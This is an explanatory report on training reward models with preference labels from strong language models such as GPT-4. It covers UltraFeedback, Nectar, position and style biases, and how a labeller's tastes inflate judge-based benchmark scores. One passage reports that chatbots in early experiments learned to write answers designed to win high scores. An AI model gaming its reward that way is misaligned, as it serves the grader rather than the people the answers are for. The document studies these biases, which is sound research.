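# Reward models trained on AI-generated preference labels, and how the labeller's style preferences reach the judge's scores

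## The steps from preference labels to benchmark scores

A reward model is a neural network that takes a prompt and an answer and returns one number, which should be higher for better answers. Developers use reward models to train chatbots on tasks that no program can check directly, such as explaining an idea or drafting a letter. Training a reward model requires many comparisons, each recording which of two answers to the same prompt is better. People made the early comparisons, but since late 2022 developers have increasingly used a strong language model such as GPT-4 to make them. A strong language model often grades the finished chatbot too, and it is sometimes the same model that made the comparisons.

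In an invented example, a user asks why bread goes stale. Answer A explains in two plain sentences that the starch in the crumb recrystallises as the loaf ages. Answer B gives the same explanation in four bullet points under a bold heading. A developer asks GPT-4 to pick the better answer, and it picks B. The developer stores the prompt with B marked as chosen and A as rejected, then repeats the process for tens of thousands of other prompts. Next, the developer trains a smaller model, the reward model, on the stored pairs until it scores chosen answers higher than rejected ones. A chatbot then answers new prompts, the reward model scores the answers, and training shifts the chatbot towards answers that score well. Finally, the developer runs the chatbot on test questions and has a grading model, perhaps GPT-4 again, compare each answer with one from a reference chatbot. The new chatbot's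 published score is the share of these comparisons it wins.

The *labeller* is the model or person that picks the better of two answers. Its verdict is a *preference label*, and a prompt with one chosen and one rejected answer is a *preference pair*. The *reward model* learns from these pairs to score any answer. The *policy* is the chatbot being trained. The *judge* is the language model that grades answers in an evaluation, and it may or may not be the labeller. Length, bold text, lists, emojis and tone are *style features* because they can change while an answer's content stays the same. A model's "taste" for a style feature means only that it picks answers with that feature more often than their content would explain.

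### From verdicts to a reward

A verdict for B over A contains no number, so training needs a rule that connects verdicts to scores. The usual rule is the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, state it for language models in this form, where *r* is the reward and *x* the prompt:

$$P(B \succ A \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,B)}}{e^{r(x,A)} + e^{r(x,B)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,B) - r(x,A)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

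The probability that the labeller prefers B is the logistic function σ of B's reward minus the other answer's reward. This probability is 50% if the rewards are equal, 73% if B's is higher by 1, and 88% if B's is higher by 2. Adding 10 to the reward of every answer to a prompt changes no prediction, so a reward is meaningful only relative to the rewards of other answers to the same prompt.

Training adjusts the reward model to make the recorded verdicts as probable as possible, which amounts to minimising this loss, averaged over all pairs:

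$$L = -\log \sigma\big(r(x, y_{\text{chosen}}) - r(x, y_{\text{rejected}})\big)$$

When the reward model scores the chosen answer 1 point above the rejected one, the loss is 0.31. When it scores the chosen answer 1 point below, the loss is 1.31, and training corrects the model almost three times as strongly. The formula doesn't include the reason for a verdict. If GPT-4 picks B because of its bullet points, the loss falls when the reward model learns to score bullet points higher, just as it would if GPT-4 had picked B for its explanation of starch and the reward model had learned to score that higher.

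In *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2023) asked the labelling model which of two answers was better and recorded the probabilities it assigned to "1" and "2", rather than only its choice. They repeated the query with the answers in reverse order and averaged the two results, so a label could be 60–40 instead of all or nothing. They remark that training a reward model on such labels is "a form of model distillation", the usual name for training one model to reproduce the outputs of another. On that description, the reward model is a small, low-compute approximation of the labeller, including whatever preferences the labeller has.

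### From a reward to a chatbot

The policy usually starts as a model that has already learned to follow instructions by imitating example answers, a stage known as supervised fine-tuning. Reinforcement learning then repeats a loop. The policy writes answers to a prompt, the reward model scores them, and an update makes the high-scoring answers more probable and the low-scoring ones less so. As Rafailov and colleagues formulate it, the goal is to maximise the average reward minus a penalty:

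$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big)$$

Here π is the policy, π_ref is a frozen copy of the starting model, and the second term is a penalty for how much the two differ, weighted by β. The penalty keeps the policy's answers close to the kind on which the reward model is accurate. Recent recipes often leave it out. *Olmo 3* (2025), which describes a family of open models, drops it because it restricts the policy's updates, and reports that training stayed stable without it.

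Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced, reaches the same objective without a separate reward model and without the loop. Its starting point is that the best policy for a given reward has a known form: the starting model's probability for each answer, multiplied by an exponential function of the reward and rescaled. Turning that equation round expresses the reward through the policy, as β times the logarithm of π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x) plus a term that depends only on the prompt. In a comparison of two answers to one prompt that extra term cancels. Substituting what remains into the Bradley–Terry loss gives

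$$L_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log\frac{\pi(y_{\text{chosen}}|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_{\text{chosen}}|x)} - \beta \log\frac{\pi(y_{\text{rejected}}|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_{\text{rejected}}|x)}\right)$$

The DPO loss trains the policy directly on the labeller's stored preference pairs, raising the probability of chosen answers relative to rejected ones. Reinforcement learning instead trains the policy on scores from a reward model, which approximates the labeller's verdicts.

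### AI feedback since 2022

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the method behind the first ChatGPT, uses preference labels from people. Reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF) uses labels from a language model. *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, December 2022) introduced the term and described how Anthropic trained an assistant to be harmless. The researchers showed a language model two answers to a harmful prompt and a principle from a short written list, the "constitution", and had it pick the answer that fitted the principle better. They used these labels only for harmlessness, kept human labels for helpfulness, and trained one reward model on both.

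In 2023, Lee and colleagues at Google compared AI labels with human labels on the same tasks, using human graders to judge the trained policies. On summarisation, the graders preferred the policy trained on AI labels to a supervised baseline 71% of the time, and the policy trained on human labels 73% of the time. When the two policies were compared directly, the graders split evenly. On harmless dialogue, the graders rated 88% of the AI-labelled policy's answers harmless, against 76% for the policy trained on human labels. Both policies wrote longer answers than the baseline, which could have swayed the graders, but both still beat it after a correction for length. The researchers estimated that AI labelling cost less than a tenth as much as human labelling. Their result is among the better reasons to think that AI labels carry information about quality, because the final judges were people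 rather than a model related to the labeller.

Open-source developers adopted the method with GPT-4 as labeller, mainly through the dataset released with *UltraFeedback* (Cui, Yuan and colleagues, 2024). It has since become routine. GPT-4.1 judged 125,000 of the roughly 260,000 preference pairs for the chat version of Olmo 3, with answers from a pool of 23 open models, according to *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026). Language models have also scored answers directly during reinforcement learning, without a separate reward model. Lee and colleagues tried this earlier, using scores from 1 to 10, and Olmo 3's developers later used a Qwen3 model with 32 billion parameters to score chat answers during training.

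Preference training is now one part of a longer process. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025), a textbook revised through November 2026, places it between supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, where a program checks the answer to a mathematics problem or runs the code. Training on human or AI preferences remains the predominant approach where no such check exists, according to *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026).

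### Where one strong model can enter

A model such as GPT-4 can write answers for other models to learn from, label pairs of answers, supply the reward model's starting weights, and judge the trained model's answers. In each role, its style and preferences can affect the final score in a different way.

A strong model's style reaches a policy most directly when the policy trains on text the strong model wrote, because the policy copies that model's sentences, formatting included. A labeller only chooses between answers, which other models may have written. Style can also pass through the weights, because developers usually make a reward model by taking an existing language model and replacing its last layer with one that outputs a single number. The reward model therefore starts with what that language model learned. Lee and colleagues used Google's PaLM 2 family, with the large version as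 labeller and the smallest version as the starting point for the reward model. Liu and colleagues considered a Qwen3 model as labeller but rejected it to prevent bias, because the models they meant to train on the labels were also Qwen3 models.

The rest of this report mainly concerns the combination of labelling and judging, but studies seldom isolate it from training on the labeller's own answers. GPT-4 labelled the UltraFeedback answers and was also one of the 17 models that wrote them. Olmo 3's developers used GPT-4.1 to label pairs and to replace older answers in the supervised training data. In one comparison, *Preference Leakage* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2025) reports that judges' bias towards related models was 23.6% after fine-tuning on the judge's own answers and 5.2% after DPO on its labels. When a study mixes training on answers with training on labels, it is easy to mistake an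 effect of imitation for an effect of labelling.

### Two kinds of benchmark

Some benchmarks test the reward model itself. The best known, *RewardBench* (Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025), has nearly 3,000 prompts, each with a chosen and a rejected answer that people have checked. The reward model scores the two answers separately and gets a point if the chosen one scores higher, so guessing yields 50%. Some pairs have a clear reason for the verdict, for example when one answer is working code and the other has a bug. Others come from chat, where one answer is better written or more thorough. The same test works for a DPO policy, since the ratio of its probabilities to the starting model's serves as a reward.

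Other benchmarks test the policy and need a judge. AlpacaEval 2.0 has 805 questions. By default, GPT-4 Turbo writes a baseline answer to each question and also judges whether that answer or the policy's is better. The policy's score is its win rate, the percentage of comparisons it wins. Because the judge favoured long answers, *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (2024) introduced a correction. *RainbowPO* (2024) describes it as a logistic regression that predicts the judge's verdict from the question, the policy's identity and the difference in length between the answers. Setting that difference to zero estimates how often the policy would win if its answers were as long as the baseline's. The correction raised the benchmark's rank correlation with Chatbot Arena, a public site where people vote between two models' answers, from 0.93 to 0.98.

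Such close agreement is a good reason to trust the judge, but it concerns the order of many models on a leaderboard. A judge can rank a hundred models much as people do and still overrate the few that learned from it. *Better Alignment with Instruction Back-and-Forth Translation* (2024) cites a similar warning from AlpacaEval's developers that length-controlled win rates may favour models fine-tuned on GPT-4's outputs.

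Arena-Hard works similarly but uses 500 harder questions, and the default judge for its second version is GPT-4.1. MT-Bench's judge can instead rate a single answer on a scale up to 10, without comparing it to a baseline. The two kinds of benchmark overlap, because RewardBench took its ordinary chat pairs from AlpacaEval and MT-Bench. Both kinds remain in use, often together. For example, *ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026), which presents a method for building preference data, reports AlpacaEval 2 and RewardBench 2 scores for the same datasets.

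### What a high score can mean

Suppose the labeller is also the judge, and a policy trained on its labels wins far more comparisons than before. Its answers may have improved in ways any careful reader would notice, or they may match the judge's preferences more closely, or both. The win rate alone does not show how much each contributed to the gain.

In the bread example, suppose the labeller's reward for B exceeds its reward for A by 1. Of this gap, 0.2 reflects easier reading, which people also value, and 0.8 reflects a preference for bullet points that people do not share. The labeller, acting as judge, would pick B 73% of the time, while human readers, whose gap is only 0.2, would pick it 55% of the time. A reward model that reproduced the labeller perfectly would push the policy towards B using the full gap of 1. It would also score perfectly on any benchmark that used the labeller's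 verdicts.

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical survey with the same title as Lambert's textbook, describes AI feedback as replacing the probability that a person prefers one answer with the probability that a model does. The survey focuses on how closely the two probabilities match and how the model's errors affect later training. These errors can lead to lost comparisons when a person is the final judge, but they count as wins when the labeller is.

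Some researchers deliberately use the same model as labeller and judge. Liu and colleagues used gpt-oss-120b both to label the training data and to grade the resulting policies on 1,000 held-out prompts. They call it the "gold-standard" judge and define success within the experiment by its verdicts, so they can measure how well different reward models pass on a known target. Leaderboard scores, by contrast, are meant to show that people would find the answers better.

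Olmo 3 shows how hard it can be to check that claim from published figures. In the 32-billion-parameter chat model, preference training raised the length-controlled AlpacaEval 2 score from 42.2 to 69.7. The same stage raised accuracy on MATH, a set of competition problems with definite answers, from 74.4 to 86.6, so the model also improved on a test where a judge's preferences can't inflate the score. It is unknown how much of the 27-point gain in chat came from the same improvement. A gain in style could also be legitimate, since Lambert describes preference training as largely a matter of style. But it is hard to tell whether the model learned a style that readers want or one that a particular labelling model happens to reward.

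## Collecting preference labels from a strong model

A labeller's style preferences enter the training data when a developer asks it to judge answers, and the form of the request affects how much they shape it. The developer chooses which models write the answers, whether the labeller scores or compares them, and which near-ties to keep. UltraFeedback, first released in 2023 with GPT-4 as the labeller, is a well-documented example of all three choices.

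### How UltraFeedback was made

Cui and colleagues began with 63,967 prompts from six public collections. They took every training question from TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions, and from FalseQA, whose questions rest on false premises. They sampled 20,000 prompts from ShareGPT, a collection of ChatGPT conversations that users posted, and 10,000 each from UltraChat and Evol-Instruct, which consist largely of machine-written prompts. The rest came from FLAN, a large set of older language-processing tasks. The researchers removed 48 prompts that overlapped with AlpacaEval or two other test sets.

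UltraFeedback collected answers from 17 models, ranging from GPT-4 to small open models such as Alpaca-7B. Four randomly chosen models answered each prompt, and each received a randomly chosen principle, such as an instruction to admit uncertainty, to make the answers more varied. If strong models always used bullet points and weak ones never did, a reward model could learn to score bullet points instead of quality. The pool therefore included models of several sizes from the same family, so that answers in a similar style would differ in quality. This weakens the correlation between style and quality in the answers, but it can't correct for a labeller that prefers a particular style.

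GPT-4 then assessed the 255,864 answers in two ways. First, it scored them from 1 to 5 on instruction-following, truthfulness, honesty (whether an answer's stated confidence fits its accuracy) and helpfulness, using a written description of what each score meant. It scored all four answers to a prompt together, which helped it apply the same standard to each, and wrote a short rationale for every score. Second, it assessed each answer separately, writing a critique with suggestions for improvement and giving an overall score from 1 to 10.

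In one published example, GPT-4 scored answers to a question about when to take vitamin D supplements. For instruction-following, it gave a short answer from Falcon-40B a 3 and its own two-paragraph answer a 4. A numbered list from Llama 2 70B and a longer prose answer from UltraLM-13B each got a 5. In its rationales, GPT-4 faulted the two lower-scoring answers for lack of detail. Readers may well want more detail, but adding it also makes an answer longer, so a score for instruction-following can reward length.

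### From scores to pairs

Cui and colleagues turned the scores into pairs by averaging each answer's scores on the four aspects and marking the answer with the higher average as chosen. The four answers to each prompt make six pairs, so the dataset could have had about 384,000 pairs. It has 340,025, and ties probably account for the difference.

Suppose four models answer the earlier question about stale bread and receive these invented scores:

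| Answer | Instruction-following | Truthfulness | Honesty | Helpfulness | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bullet points, correct | 5 | 5 | 4 | 5 | 4.75 |
| Plain prose, correct | 4 | 5 | 5 | 3 | 4.25 |
| Long and confident, partly wrong | 5 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 3.75 |
| One cautious sentence, correct | 3 | 4 | 5 | 2 | 3.50 |

No two averages are equal, so all six pairs receive a label. In one pair, the partly wrong answer beats the cautious one by 0.25, although it scored two points lower on truthfulness. Counting truthfulness twice would put the cautious answer ahead, 3.6 to 3.4. If only helpfulness counted, the partly wrong answer would also beat the plain correct one.

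A developer can discard close calls by requiring a minimum gap between the averages. A minimum of 0.5 removes only the pair in which the partly wrong answer beats the cautious one. A minimum of 1 leaves only the two pairs in which the bulleted answer beats the partly wrong one and the cautious one. This filter removes verdicts that a small change in one score could reverse, but it doesn't remove a preference that raises several scores at once. Suppose the labeller gave the bulleted answer an extra point for instruction-following and another for helpfulness because of its formatting. Without those points, its average would be 4.25, level with the plain answer, and no pair would have a gap of 1, so the stricter filter would have kept both pairs because of formatting.

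Cui and colleagues describe no minimum gap between the scores of paired answers in UltraFeedback, but they filtered one of the human-labelled datasets they combined with it, keeping only pairs in which one answer's score was more than twice the other's. UltraFeedback is also available in a smaller version of 63,000 pairs, or about one per prompt.

### Nectar and ranking many answers at once

Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, built the Nectar dataset in 2023 to train a chatbot called Starling. It has 183,000 prompts with seven answers each, according to The Decoder's *Starling-7B is a compact but capable LLM trained with AI feedback*. The answers came from models including GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 7B, and GPT-4 ranked the seven answers to each prompt. Each ranking gives 21 pairs, or 3.8 million comparisons in total.

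Zhu, Frick and colleagues, in *Starling-RM-34B*, describe a reward model that they trained on the rankings directly. Their method extends the Bradley–Terry model to more than two answers. For answers ranked from *y*₁ (best) to *y*₇ (worst), the probability of the whole ranking is

$$P(y_1 \succ \dots \succ y_7 \mid x) = \prod_{k=1}^{7} \frac{e^{r(x,y_k)}}{\sum_{j=k}^{7} e^{r(x,y_j)}}$$

The Plackett–Luce model treats a ranking of seven answers as a series of choices, first the best of the seven, then the best of the remaining six, and so on. With only two answers, it reduces to the Bradley–Terry formula. Zhu and colleagues warn that the reward model is probably biased towards GPT-4's preferences, including for longer answers and certain formats.

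GPT-4 also tended to rank whichever answers it saw first and second too highly. Nectar's developers countered this with pairwise comparisons in a random order. *Are You Sure?* (Devine, 2024) adapted the idea for a multilingual dataset. Devine shuffled the seven answers to each prompt and told GPT-4 to discuss them in a second random order before ranking them. He repeated the process five times for 2,714 prompts, changing only the two orders. Just 8.4% of top-ranked answers came top all five times, and 20.2% of bottom-ranked answers came bottom all five times.

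Devine attributes the inconsistency to many of the answers being about equally good, so that even people would struggle to rank them. He trained one chatbot on all the prompts and another on the half with the most consistent rankings. The second did as well or better in five of six languages on MT-Bench, with GPT-4 Turbo as judge. Repeated ranking is therefore useful for finding unreliable labels, but it would not reveal a steady preference for long answers, because a labeller with that preference would rank the same answers highly every time.

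Ranking fewer answers at once seems to help. *VALUEFLOW* (2026), which measures the values that answers express, found that on a fixed labelling budget, two-way comparisons were notably more accurate than requests that covered five answers. For similar reasons, *HAF-RM* (2024) picks the best two of eight answers through three rankings of four answers each, instead of ranking all eight at once.

### Choosing what to ask

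When there are many answers, scoring each one takes fewer judgements than comparing every pair. Eight answers need eight scores but 28 comparisons. Liu and colleagues mainly used scores, from 0 to 9, because comparisons would have required much more computation during reinforcement learning. Scores also always produce a consistent order, whereas a labeller that compares pairs can rank A above B, B above C, and C above A. Wen, Lou and colleagues (2025), in *CHEEMS*, found such cycles when GPT-4o compared every pair of answers to each of 27,861 Chinese prompts. They used a reward model trained on human labels to decide which comparisons to discard.

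The main drawback of scores is that they are coarse and less stable than comparisons. A labeller needs a consistent standard to score answers one at a time, and Wolfe, in *Using LLMs for Evaluation*, notes that such scores fluctuate more. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2025), in *HELPSTEER2-PREFERENCE*, collected both kinds of label from people. When two answers had the same helpfulness rating, the annotators still preferred one of them 45.5% of the time. Liu and colleagues reduced this problem during chatbot training by averaging the possible scores, weighted by their probabilities. If a judge assigns a 60% probability to a score of 7 and 40% to 8, the answer receives 7.4.

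The evidence is mixed on whether separate scores for several aspects produce better labels than one overall score. Cui and colleagues trained one reward model on averaged aspect scores and another on GPT-4's overall scores. On four datasets of human preferences, the first was right 71.0% of the time on average and the second 69.9%. The gap was wider, 65.2% to 62.0%, on a dataset that neither had trained on. However, GPT-4 saw the four answers together only when it scored the aspects, which may explain the advantage. Nvidia's HelpSteer2-Preference found a small difference in the other direction. Its reward model scored 93.0 on RewardBench after training on helpfulness ratings alone and 92.4 after training on ratings of five attributes. Separate scores also let a developer reweight the aspects later, as in the bread example.

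Asking the labeller to write out its reasoning first lets it check an answer before scoring it. Liu and colleagues used gpt-oss-120b as their labeller and tested Qwen3 models of several sizes as judges. All but the smallest agreed better with gpt-oss-120b when they reasoned first. This is only indirect evidence of better labels, because gpt-oss-120b also reasons before scoring and may agree more with models that do the same. Cui and colleagues describe GPT-4's rationales as coming before its scores, but several ratings in their published example come first, so the rationales that follow can't have influenced them. A model that the Nvidia team trained to write out a human annotator's justification before its verdict scored 88.1 on RewardBench, while a model that gave only the verdict scored 90.0.

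### Answer order

A judge's preference can depend on the order in which it sees the answers. *Large Language Models are not Fair Evaluators*, by Wang, Li and colleagues, reports that with ChatGPT as judge, changing the order alone could make the weaker Vicuna-13B beat ChatGPT on 66 of 80 questions. This bias varies widely between models. *EduBench* (2025) reports that GPT-4o picked the first answer three to seven times as often as the second, while QwQ, a reasoning model, showed little bias. Newer judges can be affected too. In *Alternating Reinforcement Learning for Rubric-Based Reward Modeling in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026), reversing every pair lowered the accuracy of a judge called RRM-7B on one test from 75.8% to 29.6%.

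The simplest remedy is to randomise the order of the answers. This needs no extra queries and prevents either answer from having an advantage across the dataset as a whole, but many individual labels will still be wrong. In *One Worse Image Flips the Winner* (2026), a study of judges for image generation, a judge that saw each pair in only one order picked the first image 62.5% of the time. In a Bradley–Terry model, that is like adding 0.51 to the reward of whichever image comes first. Suppose a labeller with the same bias compares answers A and B, and B's true reward is 0.2 higher. An unbiased labeller would pick B 55% of the time, but this one picks B 67% of the time when B comes first and 42% when B comes second.

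Asking in both orders and averaging the results brings the figure back to 55% but takes twice as many queries. Lee and colleagues produced their labels this way. In the image study, training with both orders beat training with one order by 3.84 points, although the study does not claim to show that order bias caused the difference. *HAF-RM* treats GPT's order bias as weak enough that randomising the order is sufficient. Another option is to choose a labeller with little bias, as *VALUEFLOW* did in picking Gemma 3 27B as its rater.

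Human annotators may have a slight order bias as well. In HelpSteer2-Preference, they preferred the second answer in 41.6% of tasks and the first in 36.5%, though stronger models may have written more of the second answers. When a developer randomises the order, position bias mostly adds noise to the labels. A preference for bullet points still biases them, because it favours the same kind of answer in either position.

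### Agreement between AI and human labels

Cui and colleagues asked three students to judge 400 pairs, with ties allowed, and compared their verdicts with GPT-4's. On average, GPT-4 agreed with each student 59.7% of the time, while the students agreed with one another only about 56% of the time. Random verdicts would have agreed 33% of the time. GPT-4 agreed with the students' majority vote 68.6% of the time. Wolfe cites a figure of 80% from earlier work on GPT-4 as a judge. Part of the gap may be due to how ties were handled, since random verdicts agree half the time when ties aren't allowed.

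These results show that GPT-4's labels contain a good deal of information about human preferences, but not that its errors are like human errors. Suppose each of several people picks the generally preferred answer 70% of the time, independently and with no ties. Two of them will agree on 58% of pairs of answers. Suppose a labeller always picks the generally preferred answer, except on 15% of pairs, where a preference for bullet points leads it to pick the other one. It will agree with each person 64% of the time, more often than two people agree with each other, and all of its errors will favour bullet points.

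Two labellers can also have similar average results but disagree on particular sets of questions. On 266 of the pairs, Cui and colleagues compared how often GPT-4, Claude 3 Sonnet and the majority of the students preferred the answers of the researchers' own models. The average win rates were 67.3% from GPT-4, 76.1% from Claude 3 and 64.3% from the students. Although GPT-4 and the students were close on average, GPT-4 gave the models a win rate of 61.0% on UltraChat questions and the students only 46.3%. On Evol-Instruct questions, GPT-4 gave them 57.1% and the students 68.1%. The gap between GPT-4 and Claude 3 is a reason to use more than one labelling model, because averaging their verdicts would dilute preferences that only one of them has. It would not remove preferences they share, and on UltraChat both gave higher win rates than the students.

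HelpSteer2-Preference shows how much work it can take to get consistent labels from people. For each pair, three to five annotators picked one of six options, from "Response 1 is much better" to "Response 2 is much better", or marked both answers as invalid. They could not declare a tie, and they had to justify their choice in writing. Wang and colleagues at Nvidia measured agreement with weighted kappa, which penalises large disagreements most. It is 0 when annotators agree no more than by chance and 1 when they agree perfectly. The raw labels scored 0.489.

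The researchers then kept the three most similar labels for each pair and dropped the 10% of pairs on which even those three were far apart, which raised agreement to 0.843. It reached 0.878 after they also dropped pairs whose average preference rounded to zero, which made up 22% of the samples. The final dataset has 7,118 pairs. Much of the rise comes from the filtering itself, since removing labels that disagree increases agreement among the rest. The filtered data are cleaner to train on, but the pre-filtering score of 0.489 better describes how much people agree about two chatbot answers.

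Noisy verdicts are common in both human-labelled and AI-labelled data. In *When Data is the Algorithm*, Djuhera, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) used a separate reward model to check the pairs in five open datasets. It gave the chosen answer the higher score in only 70–80% of pairs in both the AI-labelled UltraFeedback and the human-rated HelpSteer. That reward model had itself learned from preference datasets, so its disagreement with a label doesn't prove the label wrong.

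### The case for AI labels, and its limits

Wen and colleagues offer some of the best evidence for AI labels, because they tested reward models against human annotators' judgments in Chinese. They trained the same base model separately on several existing datasets. On prompts from public sources, the version trained on UltraFeedback, which GPT-4 labelled, agreed with the annotators most often, 76.8% of the time. Versions trained on the human-labelled HH-RLHF and HelpSteer2 reached 75.3% and 71.3%, while the version trained on Nectar, also labelled by GPT-4, reached only 71.6%. The datasets differ in size and prompts, so the labels may not explain the ranking, but the reward model clearly learned something from GPT-4's labels about what people prefer, even in another language.

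The researchers also compared AI and human labels within their own dataset, which has about 332,000 comparisons labelled by GPT-4o and about 38,000 labelled by people. On the public prompts, the reward model trained on GPT-4o's labels matched the human verdicts 77.8% of the time, while the model trained on human labels matched them 85.2% of the time. The second model had an advantage, because the same annotation procedure had produced both its training labels and the test. But it also scored higher on RewardBench, by 89.7% to 82.2%.

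Combining the two kinds of label worked best. Wen and colleagues used the reward model trained on human labels to filter GPT-4o's labels, then balanced the remaining pairs so that the longer answer did not win too often. This raised the scores of the reward model trained on GPT-4o's labels to 83.7% on the public prompts and 91.7% on RewardBench. Adding the human labels raised them to 85.7% and 91.9%. A modest number of human labels can therefore make a large set of AI labels much more useful, which suits a limited budget because AI labels are much cheaper.

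### Labelling models in 2025 and 2026

GPT-4 is now mainly of historical interest as a labeller, although datasets it labelled remain in use. Wen and colleagues used GPT-4o in 2025, and the developers of Olmo 3 used GPT-4.1. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) describes a set of 40 million preference pairs, of which 26 million were curated. In the curation process, people check quality, and language models use the human labels as a guide to curate the pairs that people did not label.

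In 2026, Liu and colleagues chose OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b as their labeller, partly because they could read its reasoning and train smaller judges on it. They let it generate up to 8,192 tokens (word fragments) per verdict and obtained about 164,000 training examples. Open-weight labellers can also avoid some legal restrictions. For example, Zhu and colleagues released their reward model, trained on the Nectar dataset, on the condition that no one use the dataset to compete with OpenAI.

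Labelling prompts have changed as well. Liu and colleagues told gpt-oss-120b to value precise instruction-following, accuracy, helpfulness and harmlessness, much as Cui and colleagues had told GPT-4. Liu and colleagues also added a rule against answers designed to win a high score, because chatbots in their early experiments had learned to write such answers.

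## Measuring which styles a labelling model prefers

A developer who suspects that a labeller favours bullet points can count how often they appear in the answers it chose and in those it rejected, or give it pairs of answers that differ only in their bullet points. Counting uses existing labels and real chatbot answers, but those answers differ in much more than formatting. Pair tests isolate one feature, but someone has to edit answers to make the pairs, and a preference between two nearly identical texts may matter little when answers differ in substance.

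### Counting features in chosen and rejected answers

Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *From Lists to Emojis*, counted style features in several preference datasets. GPT-4 had labelled two of them, and visitors to Chatbot Arena had labelled a third. In all three, the preferred answers were longer:

| Data | Labeller | Average words, preferred answers | Average words, other answers | Difference |
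|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval | GPT-4 | 325 | 239 | 36% |
| Chatbot Arena | People | 192 | 160 | 20% |
| UltraFeedback | GPT-4 | 198 | 175 | 13% |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that people and GPT-4 both prefer longer answers, bold text, lists, exclamation marks and an affirmative tone, such as opening with "Sure", and that GPT-4's preferences are usually stronger. Their figures don't show a stronger GPT-4 preference for every feature. In the Arena data, which people labelled, 18.5% of preferred answers and 15.8% of the others contained exclamation marks. The gap was smaller in AlpacaEval, which GPT-4 labelled, at 23.3% and 21.8%.

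Such gaps can arise even if the labeller ignores style. Suppose a strong model uses bullet points in 60% of its answers and a weak one in 20%. If a labeller that considers only correctness picks the strong model's answer 80% of the time, bullet points will appear in 52% of chosen answers and 28% of rejected ones. Counts can also hide a real preference. If the weak model used more bullet points than the strong one, they could be rarer in the chosen answers even though the labeller favoured them.

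The same problem makes it hard to say why style preferences look milder in UltraFeedback than in AlpacaEval, although GPT-4 labelled both. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the form of the request made the difference, because GPT-4 scored UltraFeedback's answers on four separate aspects, which have less to do with format than a general verdict does. That is plausible, but the answers also differed. In AlpacaEval, GPT-4 compared the answers of 258 models with answers from GPT-4. If GPT-4's answers were longer and better than most, the preferred answers would be longer on average even if the judge had no preference for length. UltraFeedback's developers chose their 17 models partly to weaken the link between style and quality. Having GPT-4 label the same answers in both ways and comparing the counts would help to separate the two explanations.

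Counts are more informative when two labellers judge answers from the same source. The Chinese dataset by Wen and colleagues comes close to this, because GPT-4o and human annotators both labelled answers that a similar range of models gave to real user instructions. The answers GPT-4o chose averaged 458 characters and those it rejected 394, a difference of 16%. The averages for the human annotators were 440 and 433, a difference of 2%. In the accompanying test set, which only people labelled, chosen answers were slightly shorter than rejected ones. GPT-4o therefore favoured longer answers more than these annotators did, though perhaps for their detail rather than their length.

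Regression, which AlpacaEval's length correction also uses, can remove some of the confounding by holding the other measured features constant. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) used it on human votes in Chatbot Arena and found that controlling for length and markdown (the symbols that produce headings, lists and bold text) changed the ranking of models. According to Arena, the site's operator, length was the dominant style factor.

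*Does Sentiment Matter Too?* (Chen, Chiang and colleagues, 2025) added emojis and tone to the analysis. In its regression, one unit of extra length adds 0.238 to the log-odds of winning, which raises an even chance to 56%. A unit of headings adds 0.029, of lists 0.020 and of bold text 0.014, each worth less than one percentage point. Emojis have a very small negative coefficient. Voters favoured a positive tone, and very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time. The researchers caution that their data are observational, so the more positive answers may also have been better.

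### Changing one feature at a time

For their pair tests, Zhang and colleagues collected answers from seven small open models to Chatbot Arena prompts. They kept answers that had a given feature and removed it to make a second version. They then had several models, including GPT-4 Turbo, compare 200 such pairs for each feature. A labeller that is indifferent to the feature should have a win rate near 50%, with each tie counting as half a win. GPT-4 Turbo's results were far from that:

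| Feature | Chose the version with it | Tie | Chose the version without it | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bold text | 80% | 19% | 1% | 89.5% |
| Affirmative tone | 78% | 21.5% | 0.5% | 88.75% |
| Links | 74.5% | 25.5% | 0% | 87.25% |
| Emojis | 73.5% | 26.5% | 0% | 86.75% |
| Exclamation marks | 62.5% | 36% | 1.5% | 80.5% |
| Lists | 44.5% | 53% | 2.5% | 75.75% |

The published win rate for lists doesn't match the 71% calculated from the published wins and ties. Both figures are far above 50%, and the preference for lists is the weakest of the six by either figure.

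GPT-4 Turbo almost never chose the plainer version. This is much better evidence of which styles it prefers than of how strongly it prefers them. When two versions have identical content, even a slight preference for formatting can decide nearly every pair. A perfectly consistent labeller that valued bold text at 0.1 points would pick the bold version every time, but it would still choose a plain answer over a bold one whenever the plain answer's content was better by 0.2 points.

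To measure how strong a style preference is, researchers have to test it against a difference in content. One of Zhang and colleagues' examples asks how long a shadow a 60-metre building casts when the sun is 22° above the horizon. Both answers give about 148.51 metres, and GPT-4 at first preferred the one with more formal notation. It reversed its verdict when the other answer had key terms in bold, although the wording was the same. Bold text and numbering also reversed its preference between answers to a question about the last word anyone will utter at the end of the world. Judging by GPT-4's verdicts, the formatting outweighed the difference in content in both examples. Zhang and colleagues do not report how often such reversals occur.

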